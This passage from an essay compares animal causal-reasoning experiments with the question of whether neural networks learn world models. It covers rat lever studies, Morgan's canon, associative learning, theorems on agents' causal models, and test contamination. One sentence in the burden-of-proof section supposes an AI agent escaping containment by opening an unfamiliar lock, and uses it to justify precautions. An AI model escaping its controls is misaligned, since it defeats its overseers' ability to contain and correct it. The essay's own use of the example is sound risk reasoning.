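Now suppose the rat makes the tone sound itself. The usual notation for this, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is do(tone). The rat's action replaces whatever normally produces the tone, so the light is exactly as likely as it was before:

P(food | do(tone)) = 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.

Hearing the tone more than triples the chance of food, but producing it doesn't change that chance. *Causal reasoning in rats' behaviour systems* (Bowers and Timberlake, 2018) compares this to pressing your own doorbell, after which the chime is no longer good evidence of a visitor.

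The second answer depends on which event causes which. If the tone caused the light and the light caused the food, then with suitable probabilities every combination of light, tone and food would occur exactly as often as before, but producing the tone would now raise the chance of food to 55%. A learner that knows only how often the events occur together can't tell these two cases apart. It needs other information, such as the order of events or experience of producing the tone itself.

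### A lever in the rat's cage

Blaisdell, Sawa and colleagues (2006) built a situation like this for rats. The methods are in Blaisdell, Sawa and Waldmann's *Supporting Online Material for Causal Reasoning in Rats* (2006). Over six days, 32 hungry rats had 24 trials of each of three kinds. In one kind, a ten-second light came before a tone. In another, the same light came before sugar water. In the third, a noise and sugar water came at the same moment. (The experimenters swapped the sounds for half the rats, and some heard clicks in place of the light.)

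Then a lever appeared in each cage for the first time. Whenever one rat pressed its lever, the tone sounded in its own cage and in a neighbour's. Both rats heard the same tones at the same times, but only one caused them. For other pairs, pressing the lever played the noise instead. The next day the rats swapped roles and heard the other sound. The experimenters counted how often each rat poked its nose into the feeder while a sound was playing.

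If the rats had learned that the light caused both the tone and the food, those that produced the tone should have poked less than those that only heard it. Producing the noise should have made no difference, because the noise had been paired directly with the food. The final analysis excluded five rats that had failed to learn that the light meant food and four whose data were lost to equipment faults. The results for the remaining 23 fitted both predictions, but the evidence that pressing mattered more for the tone than for the noise was only borderline (*p* = 0.05).

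Another experiment, with 40 rats, compared the common cause with a chain in which the tone came before the light and the light before the food. Rats trained on the chain should expect food after the tone whether or not they produced it. Between 10 and 20 seconds after the tone ended, the results again fitted the theory. While the tone was playing, however, rats that had pressed the lever poked less in both groups. Food was due during the tone for rats trained on the common cause, but in the later period for those trained on the chain. The theory gives no reason for the chain group to poke less during the tone, so something other than causal reasoning probably affected their behavior.

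Blaisdell and colleagues concluded that rats make causal inferences that associative theories of the time couldn't explain. But the training was odd because the tone and the food never followed the same presentation of the light. A rat that remembered the trials accurately would know that the tone and food never came together. Penn and Povinelli raised a related objection in 2007. For the causal explanation to work, the rats must have learned the two links separately and then combined them as if the light usually produced both effects.

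### Was the rat just busy with the lever?

A rat can't easily press a lever and poke its nose into the feeder at the same time. Dwyer, Starns and Honey (2009), in *"Causal reasoning" in rats*, repeated both experiments and found that rats poked the feeder less in the conditions where they pressed the lever more. They argued that this competition between responses could explain the original result.

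The original experimenters anticipated this objection. They noted that rats that produced the noise by pressing the lever still poked a great deal, and that rats hearing the tone pressed about as often whether or not their presses had any effect (19 and 21 presses on average). But Dwyer and Burgess (2011) explain in *Rational Accounts of Animal Behaviour?* that those totals don't show how much the rats pressed while the sounds were playing, which is when competition would matter.

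The comparison with the noise is a better reply, but the critics couldn't reproduce the result it depends on. In their experiments, pressing reduced poking in the control conditions too. Dwyer and Burgess accept that competition between responses doesn't rule out causal reasoning in rats. For example, someone turning on a sprinkler can't bring in the washing at the same time, but may still know that the sprinkler, and not rain, is wetting the windows.

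Another associative explanation is that learning "lever, then tone" during the test interferes with the memory of "light, then tone". Blaisdell's laboratory tested this in 2008 by playing clicks before the tone for some of the rats. If the explanation were right, the clicks should also have interfered, but those rats poked as much as the ones that heard the tone alone. Bowers and Timberlake (2018), in *Intervening to Learn About Effects of One's Actions*, object that the lever may have been more noticeable than the clicks.

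*Re-assessing causal accounts of learnt behavior in rats* (Burgess, Dwyer and Honey, 2012) found that a new lever reduced poking whether the training involved a common cause or a chain. The lever had no effect when rats had already learned that it might produce the tone. A rat that reasons about causes should poke less with the familiar lever than with a new one, because a lever it knows can produce the tone is a better explanation for the tone. So the lever's novelty may have mattered more than its causal role.

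### Later attempts in the original laboratory

Blaisdell's own laboratory also had trouble reproducing the effect. *Neural Investigations into Causal Interventions and Reasoning in Rats* (Wong, 2013) describes one attempt with sounds 20 decibels above the background noise and another with sounds 15 decibels above it. In the second, rats that pressed the lever averaged about 20 pokes and those that only heard the sound averaged about 32. The gap showed no sign of depending on the causal training, as Dwyer's account predicts.

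Wong suspected that loud sounds were startling the rats, and reports that the effect seemed to return at 8 decibels, the level in the original study. That explanation is possible, and a replication should use the original level, but an effect that disappears when a tone gets somewhat louder is weak evidence for a claim about how rats reason. Two further experiments tested whether the effect depends on knowing what one's actions achieve, and their results didn't match the predictions.

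The dissertation also describes an unpublished control that used electric shocks. Rats learned that the light led to both a tone and shocks, and a rat that expected shocks should stop looking for food. Competition from the lever would again make the rats that pressed it poke less, while causal reasoning would make them poke more, because a tone they had caused themselves was no sign of shocks. They poked more, which counts against simple competition, but there is another explanation. A rat that has just pressed a lever can't have been frozen with fear when the tone began, whereas its partner might have been. The experiment needed a group for which the tone had no connection with shocks.

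### What rats do before they press

Bowers and Timberlake repeated the basic comparison with 20 rats, recording their behaviour every tenth of a second. As before, rats that produced the tone poked the feeder less than their partners did while the tone played. But in the ten seconds before they pressed, they had poked the feeder more than their partners.

The partners also had levers, but theirs did nothing. Their poking followed a similar pattern around their own silent presses, with a burst beforehand and a drop afterwards. So a rat doesn't have to hear a tone, let alone work out what caused it, to poke into the feeder less for a while after pressing.

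Bowers and Timberlake explain the pattern by how rats feed. A hungry rat searches, noses into likely places, then grabs and bites anything about the size of prey, such as a lever. It presses the lever at a particular stage of this sequence, but it can hear a tone from a neighbour's lever at any stage. Bowers and Timberlake also reject the idea that pressing the lever simply competed with poking the feeder, partly because the rats that had pressed the lever spent at least as much time at the far end of the cage as their partners did. Since these rats could walk away from the lever, they could also have poked the feeder next to it.

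This explains well why pressing reduces poking, but all the rats had the common-cause training, so the experiment can't explain why the effect would depend on training, if it does. The experiment is also evidence against an associative model by Kutlu and Schmajuk, in which rats learn that pressing the lever means no food. That model predicts less interest in food generally, not a burst of poking before the press.

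Bowers and Timberlake also object to the theory itself. If the rats could see that the light was off, the tone shouldn't have made them expect food, whoever produced it, because in the example above food never comes without the light. This objection applies to the original experiment, but less clearly to the one with the chain. There, the experimenters removed the bulb before the test, and the rats may have treated the missing light as one that could have come on without their seeing it.

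Several laboratories have reproduced the finding that rats poke less after pressing the lever, so that finding is solid. But it is evidence of causal understanding only if the effect depends on what the rats learned about causes, which has not been solidly established. Bowers and Timberlake rightly add that the failure of one theory of how rats reason about causes doesn't show that rats can't reason about them.

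Even a clear success wouldn't show that rats can intervene on purpose to set off a chain of events, a limit of the original result that Torresan and Baltieri (2024) note in *Disentangled Representations for Causal Cognition*. A rat that switched on the light to get food and ignored the tone would show that it could use the distinction as well as respond to it.

### When a network reads its own output

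Language models face a similar problem whenever they write. Next-token prediction trains them on text by people who often knew things that the text hasn't yet mentioned. In a medical record, for example, "the doctor prescribed insulin" is good evidence that the patient has diabetes, because the doctor had examined the patient.

Suppose a model trained only on such records writes that sentence itself. The sentence then becomes part of its input, in the same form as the text it learned from. The model will tend to continue as though the patient had diabetes, although nobody has examined the patient. It has in effect calculated P(diabetes | prescription), when the correct quantity is P(diabetes | do(prescription)).

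The original training records contain none of the model's own actions. Further training can help if it corrects or rewards the model for what it writes, because the model then gets evidence about the consequences of its own words.

This problem doesn't arise with Othello-GPT's main training set, because a program chose each move at random from the legal ones. No hidden factor influenced the choice, so seeing a move and making one had the same implications. In records of expert play, however, moves depend on the player's judgment, which the record doesn't show. A chess master who gives up a queen may well be about to win, but a beginner who copies the habit will usually lose the queen and gain nothing.

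### What a robust agent must have learned

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that any agent that makes good decisions across a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. The result holds regardless of how the agent was designed or trained.

The proof recovers the model from the agent's decisions. For example, an agent might have to decide whether to check a feeder after a tone, when checking takes effort equivalent to 0.3 times the value of the food. Normally it should check, because the chance of food is 0.55, which is more than 0.3. If researchers tell it that a timer now produces the tone, it should stay away, because the chance of food is then only 0.16.

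To find out exactly what chance the agent's decisions imply, the researchers can change the environment again. They put food in the feeder with probability *q*, whatever else happens. If *p* is the chance of food without their help, the total is now *q* + (1 − *q*)*p*. They raise *q* until the agent starts to check. If it does so at *q* = 1/6, then

1/6 + (5/6)*p* = 0.3,

so *p* = 0.16. The researchers now have P(food | do(tone)) without having looked inside the agent. With enough changes of this kind, they can recover the other probabilities, and also the direction of each causal link, because changing a cause alters its effects but changing an effect leaves its causes alone.

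The theorem assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the other events that determine its reward, as checking a feeder doesn't affect the light. It also assumes that the best decision depends on the environment, since otherwise an agent could make the same choice every time and learn nothing, and that the agent can tell what has changed. An agent whose decisions are slightly worse than the best must still have learned an approximate model. The model covers only the part of the environment that affects the agent's reward.

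For test designers, the theorem's most useful implication is that an agent without a causal model will make poor decisions under some change in its environment. But the theorem requires good decisions across a huge range of changes, far more than any ordinary set of control conditions covers.

### What a general agent must be able to predict

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens and colleagues (2025) consider an agent that can pursue many goals in a single environment. They prove that if the agent is good enough at goals with many steps, its choices reveal how likely each action is to lead from one state to another.

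Suppose a lever delivers food with an unknown probability. Researchers let an agent succeed either by getting food at most *k* times in 100 presses or by getting it more than *k* times, and its first move must show which outcome it is aiming for. A capable agent will aim for more than *k* when *k* is small and at most *k* when *k* is large. If it switches at about *k* = 30, the probability must be about 0.3. Goals with more presses give more precise estimates.

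Another theorem in the same paper shows that an agent looking only one step ahead needn't know these probabilities. If one lever gives food 30% of the time and another 20%, the agent should press the first, but it should also press the first if the figures were 90% and 10%. So a simple choice between two levers, rakes or ends of a tube reveals very little about how well a subject can predict the result of each option.

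This theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and probabilities that never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other and see the whole state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that can see only part of the state.

The 2025 theorem concerns what an agent knows about the effects of its own actions. An agent could predict those effects perfectly without knowing which parts of the environment cause which, or what would happen if the environment worked differently. The 2024 theorem covers that knowledge too, but applies only to agents that succeed under many more conditions. Richens and colleagues suggest that the abilities described in the two theorems may belong to a hierarchy, in which each ability requires a certain degree of causal knowledge.

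Neither theorem shows that any existing network has a world model, because neither shows that any network is capable enough to meet its conditions. Neither applies to the orbit transformer, which makes predictions but no decisions. They also don't show that training a network to predict will produce the kind of agent they describe.

Both proofs also show only that the agent "contains" a model in the sense that someone could work it out from the agent's choices by asking a long series of questions. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition requires that a simple probe could find the model in the network, but the theorems don't. A vast set of rules that gave the right choices would satisfy them equally well. Nor would the theorems settle Povinelli's question, because a chimpanzee could have an excellent causal model made up entirely of things it can see and feel, with no idea of force or gravity.

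### Testing a network on an unfamiliar machine

People have written that moving a barometer's needle won't bring a storm, so a language model can repeat it. Testing whether the model can work out such things itself requires a system that nobody has written about.

A test could use an invented machine with a lamp, a buzzer and a valve. The model gets several hundred records of the machine running, which show the order of events. It then has to estimate how likely the valve is to open if the model hears the buzzer, and how likely if the model sounds the buzzer itself. In one version of the machine, the lamp comes on first and causes both the buzzer to sound and the valve to open. In the other, the buzzer causes the lamp to come on, and the lamp causes the valve to open. Each combination of events is as common in one version as in the other, and the probabilities are the same as in the example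 of the light, tone and food.

| How the model answers | Lamp first: hears buzzer | Lamp first: sounds buzzer | Buzzer first: hears buzzer | Buzzer first: sounds buzzer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts which events go together | 55% | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Ignores whatever it caused itself | 55% | 16% | 55% | 16% |
| Works out what causes what | 55% | 16% | 55% | 55% |

The second row shows why the test includes both versions. A model could have learned a rule from textbooks that an action breaks the link between events, and apply it everywhere. Such a model would pass a test that used only the common cause, just as a rat that always loses interest in the feeder after pressing a lever would. The instructions should also say that the machine has no hidden parts, because otherwise something unseen could cause both the buzzer and the lamp.

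In some of their questions about videos with altered physics, Zhang and colleagues ask what would have happened under normal physics. These questions come closer to "doing" than questions about what a video shows, because the model has to imagine a change. The results on them are mixed and give little sign of a dependable ability.

For a network without language, like the orbit transformer, researchers could intervene by giving the planet a sudden push partway through a simulated orbit, then let the network see a few positions from the new path before it predicts the rest. Liu and colleagues' two-position network should adjust almost at once, because the latest two positions already reflect the push. Their hundred-position network fits an ellipse to the whole history, so its predictions should be wrong until the old path has dropped out of its context.

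## Is the associative or heuristic explanation the simpler one?

The British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan had a dog that opened a gate by lifting the latch with its head. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the dog first lifted the latch by accident and eventually learned to repeat the trick, but a visitor might have thought it understood latches. To guard against such mistakes, Morgan's canon forbids explaining an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one could have produced it.

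Morgan did not treat his canon as a case of Ockham's razor, the general preference for simple explanations, though many psychologists now do. He wrote that "the simplicity of an explanation is no necessary criterion of its truth", and thought it was often simpler to explain an animal's behaviour as if the animal were a person.

People have also drawn different rules from the canon, and Fitzpatrick's *Against Morgan's Canon* distinguishes them. Some early twentieth-century behaviourists took it as a ban on explaining animal behaviour by thoughts at all. Many later writers say researchers should accept the lower explanation whenever it fits the data. Others say only that researchers should not accept the higher explanation until they have excluded the lower. The difference matters when an experiment is inconclusive. If nobody can tell whether a crow understands support or follows a rule about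 holes, the second version of the canon leads to the conclusion that it follows a rule, while the third leads to no conclusion.

### Simpler in what way?

In *Simple minds*, Heyes (2012) discusses an experiment in which Horner and colleagues let six female chimpanzees pick coloured tokens from a bucket. Every token earned the chooser a slice of banana wrapped in paper. Tokens of one colour also earned a slice for a chimpanzee next door, and the six chose that colour more often than the other. When nobody was next door, they chose at random.

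Horner's team took this as evidence that chimpanzees are sensitive to the needs of others. Heyes offers an associative explanation. The chimpanzees heard paper rustling just before they ate banana, so the sound may have become rewarding in itself, as the bell did for Pavlov's dogs. They may then have preferred the token that fed two chimpanzees because it produced twice as much rustling.

It is natural to call the rustling explanation simpler, but that depends on the kind of simplicity. Voudouris, in *Cognitive Simplicity as an Idealization*, lists nine definitions in use among comparative psychologists. Some of them, along with length of description, rank these two explanations differently:

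| What counts as simple | Simpler explanation | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A lower faculty | Rustling | Morgan ranked learning by association below reason |
| Fewer mental processes | Rustling | Chimpanzees learn by association anyway, so concern for others is an addition |
| Less computation | Probably rustling | The chimpanzee need not keep track of what its neighbour wants |
| A shorter description | Either | Concern for others might also explain many other kinds of helping |
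| Less past experience | Concern for others | Paper must go with banana several times before its sound is rewarding |
| Fewer evolutionary changes | Sometimes concern for others | It depends on what related species do |

It is easy to miscount how many times a trait must have evolved. Suppose that humans help out of concern for others and that monkeys don't. This concern could have evolved just once whether or not chimpanzees share it, before the human and chimpanzee lines split if they do and after the split if they don't.

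Now suppose orangutans, which are more distantly related to humans than chimpanzees are, also help others out of concern. If chimpanzees do too, a single evolutionary change in an early ape is enough to explain it. If they don't, at least two changes are needed, because concern either evolved twice or evolved once and then disappeared in chimpanzees. The explanation with the higher faculty now needs fewer evolutionary changes, even though it gives chimpanzees more mental processes.

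Simplicity can be measured in so many ways that each side can usually find a measure that favors its explanation. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Ockham's Razor* notes that people have used the razor both to attack and to defend the claim that chimpanzees attribute mental states to others. Anyone who calls an explanation simpler should therefore name the measure and say why it bears on which explanation is true.

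Voudouris concludes that looking for simpler explanations helps researchers think of alternatives but is a bad way to choose between them. In 2020 researchers described two puffins, one in Wales and one in Iceland, that seemed to scratch themselves with sticks. Critics suggested that the birds might have scratched themselves by accident while playing with the sticks or gathering them for a nest. These alternatives seemed simpler than tool use, but puffins already select and handle nest material, so using a stick as a tool might not require any new ability.

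### Should association win by default?

Morgan had an evolutionary argument for the canon. The philosopher Elliott Sober used to think it failed, because Morgan assumed evolution could strengthen or weaken any faculty independently, so an animal could have a higher faculty without a lower one. Clatterbuck and Sober (2025), in *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*, find a better argument in Morgan's work. Its premises are that an animal with a higher faculty must also have the lower one, and that a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new advantage. So if the lower faculty already produces some useful behaviour, the higher one can't have evolved to produce it.

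Clatterbuck and Sober mainly aim to explain this reasoning, not to defend the canon. The reasoning has an obvious gap, because a faculty that evolved for one purpose may serve others. If apes had evolved an idea of weight to choose hammers, they might well use it to find a full bottle of juice, even if a simple association would have been enough.

In 2005 Sober also proposed calling one mechanism "higher" than another if it makes possible everything the other does and something more. Buckner's *Two Approaches to the Distinction between Cognition and 'Mere Association'* (2011) uses this definition to explain when the lower explanation is preferable. Suppose animals with the higher mechanism would show the extra behaviour in 60% of suitable tests, and animals without it never would. The chance of three failures in a row is then 0.4³, or about 6%, for an animal with the higher mechanism and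 100% for one without it, so three failures favour the lower explanation by about 16 to 1.

An animal's failures to show the extra behaviour are a good reason to believe the lower explanation, but that reason comes from evidence. We don't have that evidence if nobody has given the animal a fair chance to show the behaviour.

The most practical argument for taking association seriously is that it is widespread. Buckner mentions conditioning in sea slugs, in fruit flies and even in rats' spinal cords after researchers cut the connection to the brain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Irina Mikhalevich's objection that if researchers credit association whenever it fits the data, it will look more widespread than it is.

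The objection is weaker against the survey Heyes cites, which looked for effects characteristic of associative learning and found them in fish, amphibians, reptiles and birds. Most animals can therefore almost certainly learn by association, but the survey doesn't show whether they did so in a particular experiment.

Fitzpatrick thinks no general default is justified. If people tend to overestimate animals, a rule that makes them underestimate animals replaces one error with another. Such a rule can also discourage good research. When Karl von Frisch began to study honeybees, the simpler explanation was that bees followed the scent of returning foragers, not that they told each other where food was. Von Frisch took decades to establish that they communicate by dancing. Fitzpatrick instead proposes Evidentialism, the view that nobody should endorse an explanation, higher or lower, unless the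 evidence favours it over its rivals.

Heyes defends associative learning but reaches a similar position, and warns against two shortcuts. One is "association-blindness", the habit of crediting an animal with understanding without considering associations, as in the token experiment. The other is "simple-mindedness", the assumption that an associative explanation should be preferred if it fits the evidence. Associative learning also contributes to human judgments about causes, and people who learn associations efficiently tend to score higher on IQ tests, so relying on it isn't a sign of a lesser mind.

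The remaining task is to find where the explanations make different predictions. In the token experiment, an experimenter could leave the banana unwrapped. If the chimpanzees still favoured the token that fed their neighbour, that would be evidence against the rustling explanation.

According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, a 2025 survey of more than 200 comparative psychologists suggests that they don't understand the canon as a rule about association and cognition. Some of the philosophers' criticism may therefore not apply to what psychologists do in practice.

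### An associative learner that builds models

Even a researcher who wants to keep association as the null hypothesis has to say how much an associative learner can do. Experimenters usually rule out simple associations, such as one between a black disc and lost food. In *Unlimited Associative Learning as a Null Hypothesis*, Halina asks what happens to this method if animals have the far more powerful form of associative learning that Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka describe.

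An animal that can link almost anything with anything else encounters more coincidences than it can learn. Ginsburg and Jablonka propose that it handles this by building a generative model, which is an internal model that predicts what its senses will detect next. When a prediction is wrong, the animal either revises the model or acts to make its sensations match the prediction. Because it learns mainly from reliable errors, it should learn about solidity and support more readily than colour.

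Young crows and ravens spend much of their time handling objects, which gives such a model plenty to learn from. The model also has several levels, and the higher ones can represent a hidden cause shared by many inputs that look different. A rook could therefore apply what it had learned about surfaces to a tube it had never seen, which would explain the success of the one rook that solved every version of the two-trap tube.

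By the usual rules, researchers would now have to exclude unlimited associative learning before crediting any rook with causal reasoning. Halina concludes instead that the rules are wrong. A statistical null hypothesis has special status because it makes an exact prediction. If a bird is guessing between two ends of a tube, it has about a 2% chance of being right on 15 or more of 20 trials. "The bird used association" predicts no particular score until someone specifies what the bird associated with what. It is a claim about what caused the behavior, as is "the bird reasoned", so both have to be judged by the same standard.

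Halina allows that association might still be a better explanation than causal reasoning if those were the only two possibilities, because there is stronger evidence that association is common among vertebrates.

This is speculative as an account of rooks, because nobody has shown that they have such models, but it is much stronger as an argument about method. "Association" describes how an animal learns, while "causal understanding" describes what it ends up representing. If learning by association can produce a representation of solidity, then showing that an animal learned that way does not show that it lacks causal understanding.

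### Connection strengths in networks

This point applies with special force to neural networks, because the method by which they learn is known, and it is closely related to the standard model of conditioning. In that model, named after Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner, each cue *i* has a strength *w*ᵢ, and *x*ᵢ is 1 if the cue is present and 0 if it isn't. The animal predicts the sum of the strengths of the cues present. If the outcome is λ, each strength then changes by

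Δ*w*ᵢ = η *x*ᵢ (λ − Σ *w*ⱼ*x*ⱼ),

where η sets the speed of learning and the bracket contains the error in the prediction.

Suppose a light already predicts a shock perfectly, so its strength and λ are both 1. If a noise then accompanies the light, the prediction error is zero and the animal learns nothing about the noise. Psychologists call this blocking, and the survey Heyes cites includes it.

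A single-layer network that adjusts its weights to reduce its squared error follows the same formula. Larger networks also learn only by adjusting connection strengths. In that sense all their learning is associative, including the learning that led Othello-GPT to represent the board. Because every trained network learned by adjusting connections, evidence that a particular network did so can't count against its having a world model.

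*What can associative learning do for planning?* points out that people admire associative learning in programs that have mastered video games, Go and chess, yet many researchers dismiss it as too crude to explain flexible behaviour in animals. The comparison slightly overstates what association achieved, since the Go and chess programs also searched through possible future moves. Still, anyone who thinks association is too weak to explain a chimpanzee's behaviour should at least say which kind of associative learning they mean.

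### "Just a next-token predictor"

Some critics of language models argue that a system trained only to predict the next token can't do anything that deserves to be called thinking. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, call this a form of "Justaism", which means dismissing a system as "just" something without saying what it lacks. They parody the argument by calling humans "just next-child producers", because evolution selected their ancestors for leaving descendants. Humans are evidence that a simple objective can produce a complicated system.

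Hussain and colleagues acknowledge that evolution took place in a world that may have been much richer than a collection of text. But people had reasons for writing most of that text, so a model might predict it better by representing those reasons. Some theories of the brain also treat prediction as its basic task. And most language models are now trained further with rewards for helpful or correct answers, so they no longer learn only to predict the next token.

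The parody shows that a simple objective doesn't guarantee a simple system, but it can't show that next-token prediction produces thought. Othello-GPT is a more direct, though modest, counterexample for world models. It was trained only to predict the next token, yet it represents the board and uses that representation.

"It's just a predictor" is also a poor alternative to the claim that a network has a world model, because both can be true. The rule "pull away from the black disc" is a real alternative to causal understanding, because the two predict different choices in some tubes. To offer a comparable alternative, a sceptic about a language model has to propose a heuristic and say where it would fail. Hussain and colleagues do not object to critics who point to specific failures or argue from a theory of meaning.

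### One law or many local rules

Simplicity can also matter because the learner itself may do better with a simpler model, whatever researchers prefer. *Chimpanzee Mindreading and the Value of Parsimonious Mental Models* (2015) takes this approach to whether chimpanzees understand other minds. It applies the criteria that scientists use to choose between statistical models to the chimpanzee's own model of behaviour.

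Those criteria penalise a model for each quantity it must estimate, because a model with many adjustable quantities can fit chance patterns in past data and predict badly. A model that includes a higher faculty may be penalised less. In the earlier example of an animal with four signs of weight and five uses for them, separate rules needed 20 links, while a single estimate of weight needed nine.

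Description length makes a similar comparison possible for networks. Suppose a learner has to store the answers to *n* sums, each of which adds two numbers from 0 to 99. There are 199 possible answers, so a plain list takes log₂ 199 ≈ 7.6 bits per sum. A rough rule that narrows each answer to ten neighbouring numbers leaves only log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits per sum to fill in. Column addition, the method children learn at school, leaves nothing. If the rough rule takes 100 bits to write down and column addition takes 700 (both figures are invented), the totals are:

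| Number of sums | List of answers | Rough rule plus corrections | Column addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 76 bits | 133 bits | 700 bits |
| 100 | 764 bits | 432 bits | 700 bits |
| 1,000 | 7,640 bits | 3,420 bits | 700 bits |

Whether heuristics are simpler than a world model depends on how much they have to cover. Memorising the answers is simplest for ten sums, the heuristic is simplest for a hundred, and the general method is simplest for a thousand. Newton's law is likewise a very short way to describe a million different orbits, though it is longer than necessary for describing just one.

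Which explanation is simpler also depends on how the learner represents its rules. An operation that takes only a few symbols to write down may require more neurons than a collection of rules that looks clumsy on paper.

### When a preference for simplicity finds the hidden variables

Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025), in *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, prove that a preference for simple functions can lead a learner to recover the hidden variables that generate its data. In their setting, hidden variables *z* generate each observation *x* without loss of information, and every variable is +1 or −1. The learner has a world model if its internal representation recovers *z*, apart from a simple change such as reordering.

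Accurate answers alone can't guarantee this, because many other representations support the same answers. Zhang and colleagues therefore assume that the learner prefers functions of low degree. Any function of these variables is a weighted sum of products, and its degree is the number of variables in the longest product. The colour of an Othello disc, for example, was *m* × *t*, which has degree 2. If the learner computes something in stages, the degrees of the stages add up.

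In a simplified case, a learner receives six variables. The product of the first three is a hidden variable *a*, and the product of the other three is a hidden variable *b*. A task that depends on *ab* has degree 6 if the learner works straight from the input. If it computes *a* and *b* first, those two steps have degree 3 each and multiplying the results adds 2, for a total of 8, so the direct solution is simpler when there is only one task.

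But the learner needs to compute *a* and *b* only once. For *n* different tasks of this kind, the total is 6*n* for separate solutions and 6 + 2*n* for solutions that share *a* and *b*. With two tasks, sharing already gives the lower total, 10 rather than 12, and with 20 tasks it gives 46 rather than 120.

Zhang and colleagues prove general versions of both results. For a single task, going through a representation never lowers the total degree. With many tasks, a shared representation lowers the total degree once its savings across the tasks add up to more than *d*², where *d* is the number of hidden variables. They suggest that next-token prediction counts as many tasks, since continuing different texts requires different things.

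Which representation does best depends on the tasks. All representations that keep the necessary information do equally well on average if every possible task is equally likely. But if tasks that are simple functions of the hidden variables come up more often, then as the number of tasks grows without limit, the solution of lowest degree recovers every hidden variable, though possibly in a different order or with flipped signs.

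This result is encouraging for anyone who expects networks to learn world models, but it rests on strong assumptions. It assumes that training finds the solution of lowest degree, whereas earlier experiments showed only that many kinds of network tend towards low-degree functions. It also assumes that a few tasks require the hidden variables more or less directly, although these tasks can be very rare. The theorem concerns only the state of the world, because it assumes nothing about how the hidden variables affect one another.

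Finally, the network's units have to suit the tasks. The ReLU, a common unit, outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged. A network of ReLUs can approximate a parabola with many short straight lines, but beyond the training data it continues in a straight line. Zhang and colleagues replaced half of these units with ones that either squared their input or left it unchanged, and the networks extended such curves much better.

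The same change helped a transformer predict the motion of thrown and colliding objects with unfamiliar speeds and sizes, even though the standard version had also fitted its training data almost perfectly. Squaring gives the network a useful hint about thrown objects, because their height depends on the square of time. So a network may seem to miss a simple law partly because the law isn't simple to express with the network's units.

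### Arithmetic by rules of thumb

In 2024 Nikankin and colleagues found that several language models did simple arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", neither a general algorithm nor memorised answers. The theorem might lead one to expect a general method, since language models learn from an enormous variety of text and addition is so regular. The researchers identified a small set of neurons that each responded to a pattern in the numbers, such as one number falling within a certain range, and boosted answers that fitted the pattern. Given 47 + 28, for instance, one neuron might boost answers in the seventies and another answers that end in 5, and only 75 would get a boost from both. Combinations of these heuristics accounted for most of the models' accuracy.

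Later studies found more order. In 2025 Kantamneni and Tegmark reported that three medium-sized language models represent numbers along a helix, a spiral that repeats at regular intervals, and add them in a way that resembles combining rotations. When Anthropic researchers traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, they found two parallel routes, one that estimated the size of the answer and one that worked out its last digit.

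These accounts may be partly compatible. A neuron that responds to numbers ending in 9 looks like a heuristic when studied alone, but it could be part of a method based on repeating cycles. Othello-GPT raised a similar difficulty, because many of its local rules together amounted to the rule of the game.

The results also don't contradict the theorem, which describes the simplest solution but doesn't predict what training will find. Most sums in ordinary text probably involve small numbers, and a modest collection of rough rules may be simple enough for those. None of these models is current, so the studies are better evidence that training can produce piecemeal rules than that today's models still rely on them.

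### Where should the burden of proof lie?

One side's failure to prove its case doesn't show that the other side is right. The claim that a network uses heuristics is a claim about what happens inside it, so it needs evidence just as much as the claim that it has a world model. We should follow Fitzpatrick's rule and say that we don't know which explanation is correct until the evidence favours one.

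The starting odds still vary from case to case. Both the sums and the theorem suggest that heuristics are more likely when a network has trained on a narrow task with little variety, and that a shared model becomes more likely as the number of tasks grows. This is a reason to look at the training before the test.

Decisions are different from beliefs, because people often have to act before the evidence is in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Jonathan Birch's proposal that when research on animals will guide policy, scientists should adjust their standard of evidence to the harm that each kind of error would do. The proposal concerns mental states that matter for welfare, and even its supporters disagree about where to set the bar. The reasoning is general, though. Let *p* be the probability that a system has a certain model, *A* the cost of wrongly assuming that it does,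 and *B* the cost of wrongly assuming that it doesn't. Assuming that it does is the better bet when

*p* > *A* / (*A* + *B*).

If losing a spacecraft would be nine times as bad as needlessly using an ordinary physics program, engineers should be more than 90% sure that a network has a suitable model of gravity before they let it steer the craft around an unfamiliar star. A company guarding against an AI agent's escape should act on a much lower probability. If an escape would be nine times as bad as an unnecessary precaution, the precaution is justified when the chance that the agent could work out how to open an unfamiliar kind of lock is just over 10%.

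Someone who put the probability at 50% in both cases could, without contradiction, refuse to trust the network with the spacecraft and also fit a better lock. The consequences of a mistake affect what to do, but they are no reason to change the 50% estimate.

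## Where does the comparison between animals and networks fail?

Unlike a chimpanzee that meets a trap tube for the first time, a large language model has probably read about the task, because psychologists have been publishing descriptions of it, with the right answers, for more than thirty years. The model has also learned from many human explanations of why things fall. If it answers a question about the tube correctly, it may have got the answer from someone who understood the problem.

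If a system learned from human text, we can't credit it with a causal model on the grounds that it had no easier way to get the answer. It may still have such a model, since people learn much of their physics from other people too. This problem affects only networks trained on human text, which excludes Othello-GPT and the orbit transformer.

### Test questions in the training data

Contamination means that a model's training data includes test material. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several ways this can happen. Developers may collect a file of test questions along with the rest of the web, or collect blog posts, teaching materials and solution write-ups that reword a question but keep its structure. Fine-tuning data may contain similar questions, and some developers include test questions on purpose.

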